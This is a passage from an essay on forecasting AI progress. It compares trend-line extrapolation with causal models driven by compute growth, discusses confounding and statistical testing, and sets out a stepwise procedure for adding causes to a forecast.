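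Puy and colleagues don't claim that every extra parameter widens the range. In their simulations, some models with more influential parameters were no more uncertain than simpler ones. They also studied the spread of the results, not their accuracy. A simple model can have a narrow range because it leaves out something important, and a wider range may then reflect the real uncertainty better. A longer chain therefore has to be tested on the accuracy of its forecasts, not just the width of its range.

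### When someone controls the input

Governments and companies often want to know what would happen if they changed an input themselves. Suppose a government considers a rule that would halve compute growth. The rule would set $c$ at 0.5, so the government doesn't need to predict it. Using the trend line would mean assuming that the rule has no effect, an error of 0.75 doublings a year in the example. The causal estimate has a typical error of 0.45, and it is the better guide as long as the effect of compute is larger than the standard error of its estimate.

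Such an estimate has to separate the effect of compute on progress from the correlation between them. Lafond and colleagues point out that falling costs can raise production, because cheaper products sell better, just as rising production can lower costs. AI has a similar loop in which better systems bring in revenue that pays for more compute. A regression on past data may therefore count some of the progress that paid for compute as an effect of compute, which would lead a forecaster to overestimate the effect of a compute cap. Whitfill and colleagues avoid this problem for training compute by comparing systems of different sizes that use the same algorithms, but the problem remains for the compute that developers use for experiments.

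A good forecasting record doesn't prove that a model has the right causes. Shmueli gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which sailors kept using to navigate long after astronomers had rejected the theory behind it. Similarly, a model of AI progress might predict well for years because compute, staff and spending all grow together, and then poorly predict the effect of a rule that changes only one of them.

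### An order of work

Forecasters can build a causal model in steps that let others check whether each addition helped.

1. Publish the baseline first, with its data, its starting year and a range.
2. Add one cause. State its expected effect, its expected path and a standard error for each, and check that the squared relative errors add up to less than 1.
3. Decide how much of the correction to apply before the outcome is known. One half is a sensible default.
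4. Keep the cause if the error falls on later data. Otherwise remove it, or keep it only for conditional forecasts.
5. Report the complex model's forecast beside the simple one.

Adding causes one at a time shows which one changed the forecast. The AI Futures Project did part of this when it divided its five-year revision among four changes to the model. But it measured how far each change moved the predicted date, not whether it made forecasts more accurate.

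The fourth step is difficult with so little data. Ashley, in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asks how many later observations a forecaster needs before a fall in squared error is significant. In the simplest case, where the two models' errors are independent, the answer follows from a standard statistical distribution. For the one-year forecasts in the table above, where the line's mean squared error is 21% larger than the causal model's, the forecaster would need about 300 yearly forecasts. Because the two models share the same shocks, a test that compares them year by year needs fewer, but still about 130.

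Forecasters can learn faster by grading the parts of the correction separately. After one year, they can compare actual compute growth with their forecast, which avoids the noise in the time horizon. They can also test their estimate of compute's effect on new model families whose members differ in size but share algorithms. If either estimate misses by more than its stated standard error allows, they should raise the standard error and apply less of the correction. These checks can't show that the whole model forecasts better than the line, but they can reveal a bad input long before the final score does.

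Reporting both forecasts shows how much the added cause changes the result. In the example where compute growth halves, the forecaster would publish 3 doublings for the trend line, 2.25 for the causal model and 2.5 for the mixture. A reader who doubts that compute growth will slow can then use the forecast of 3 without reworking the model.
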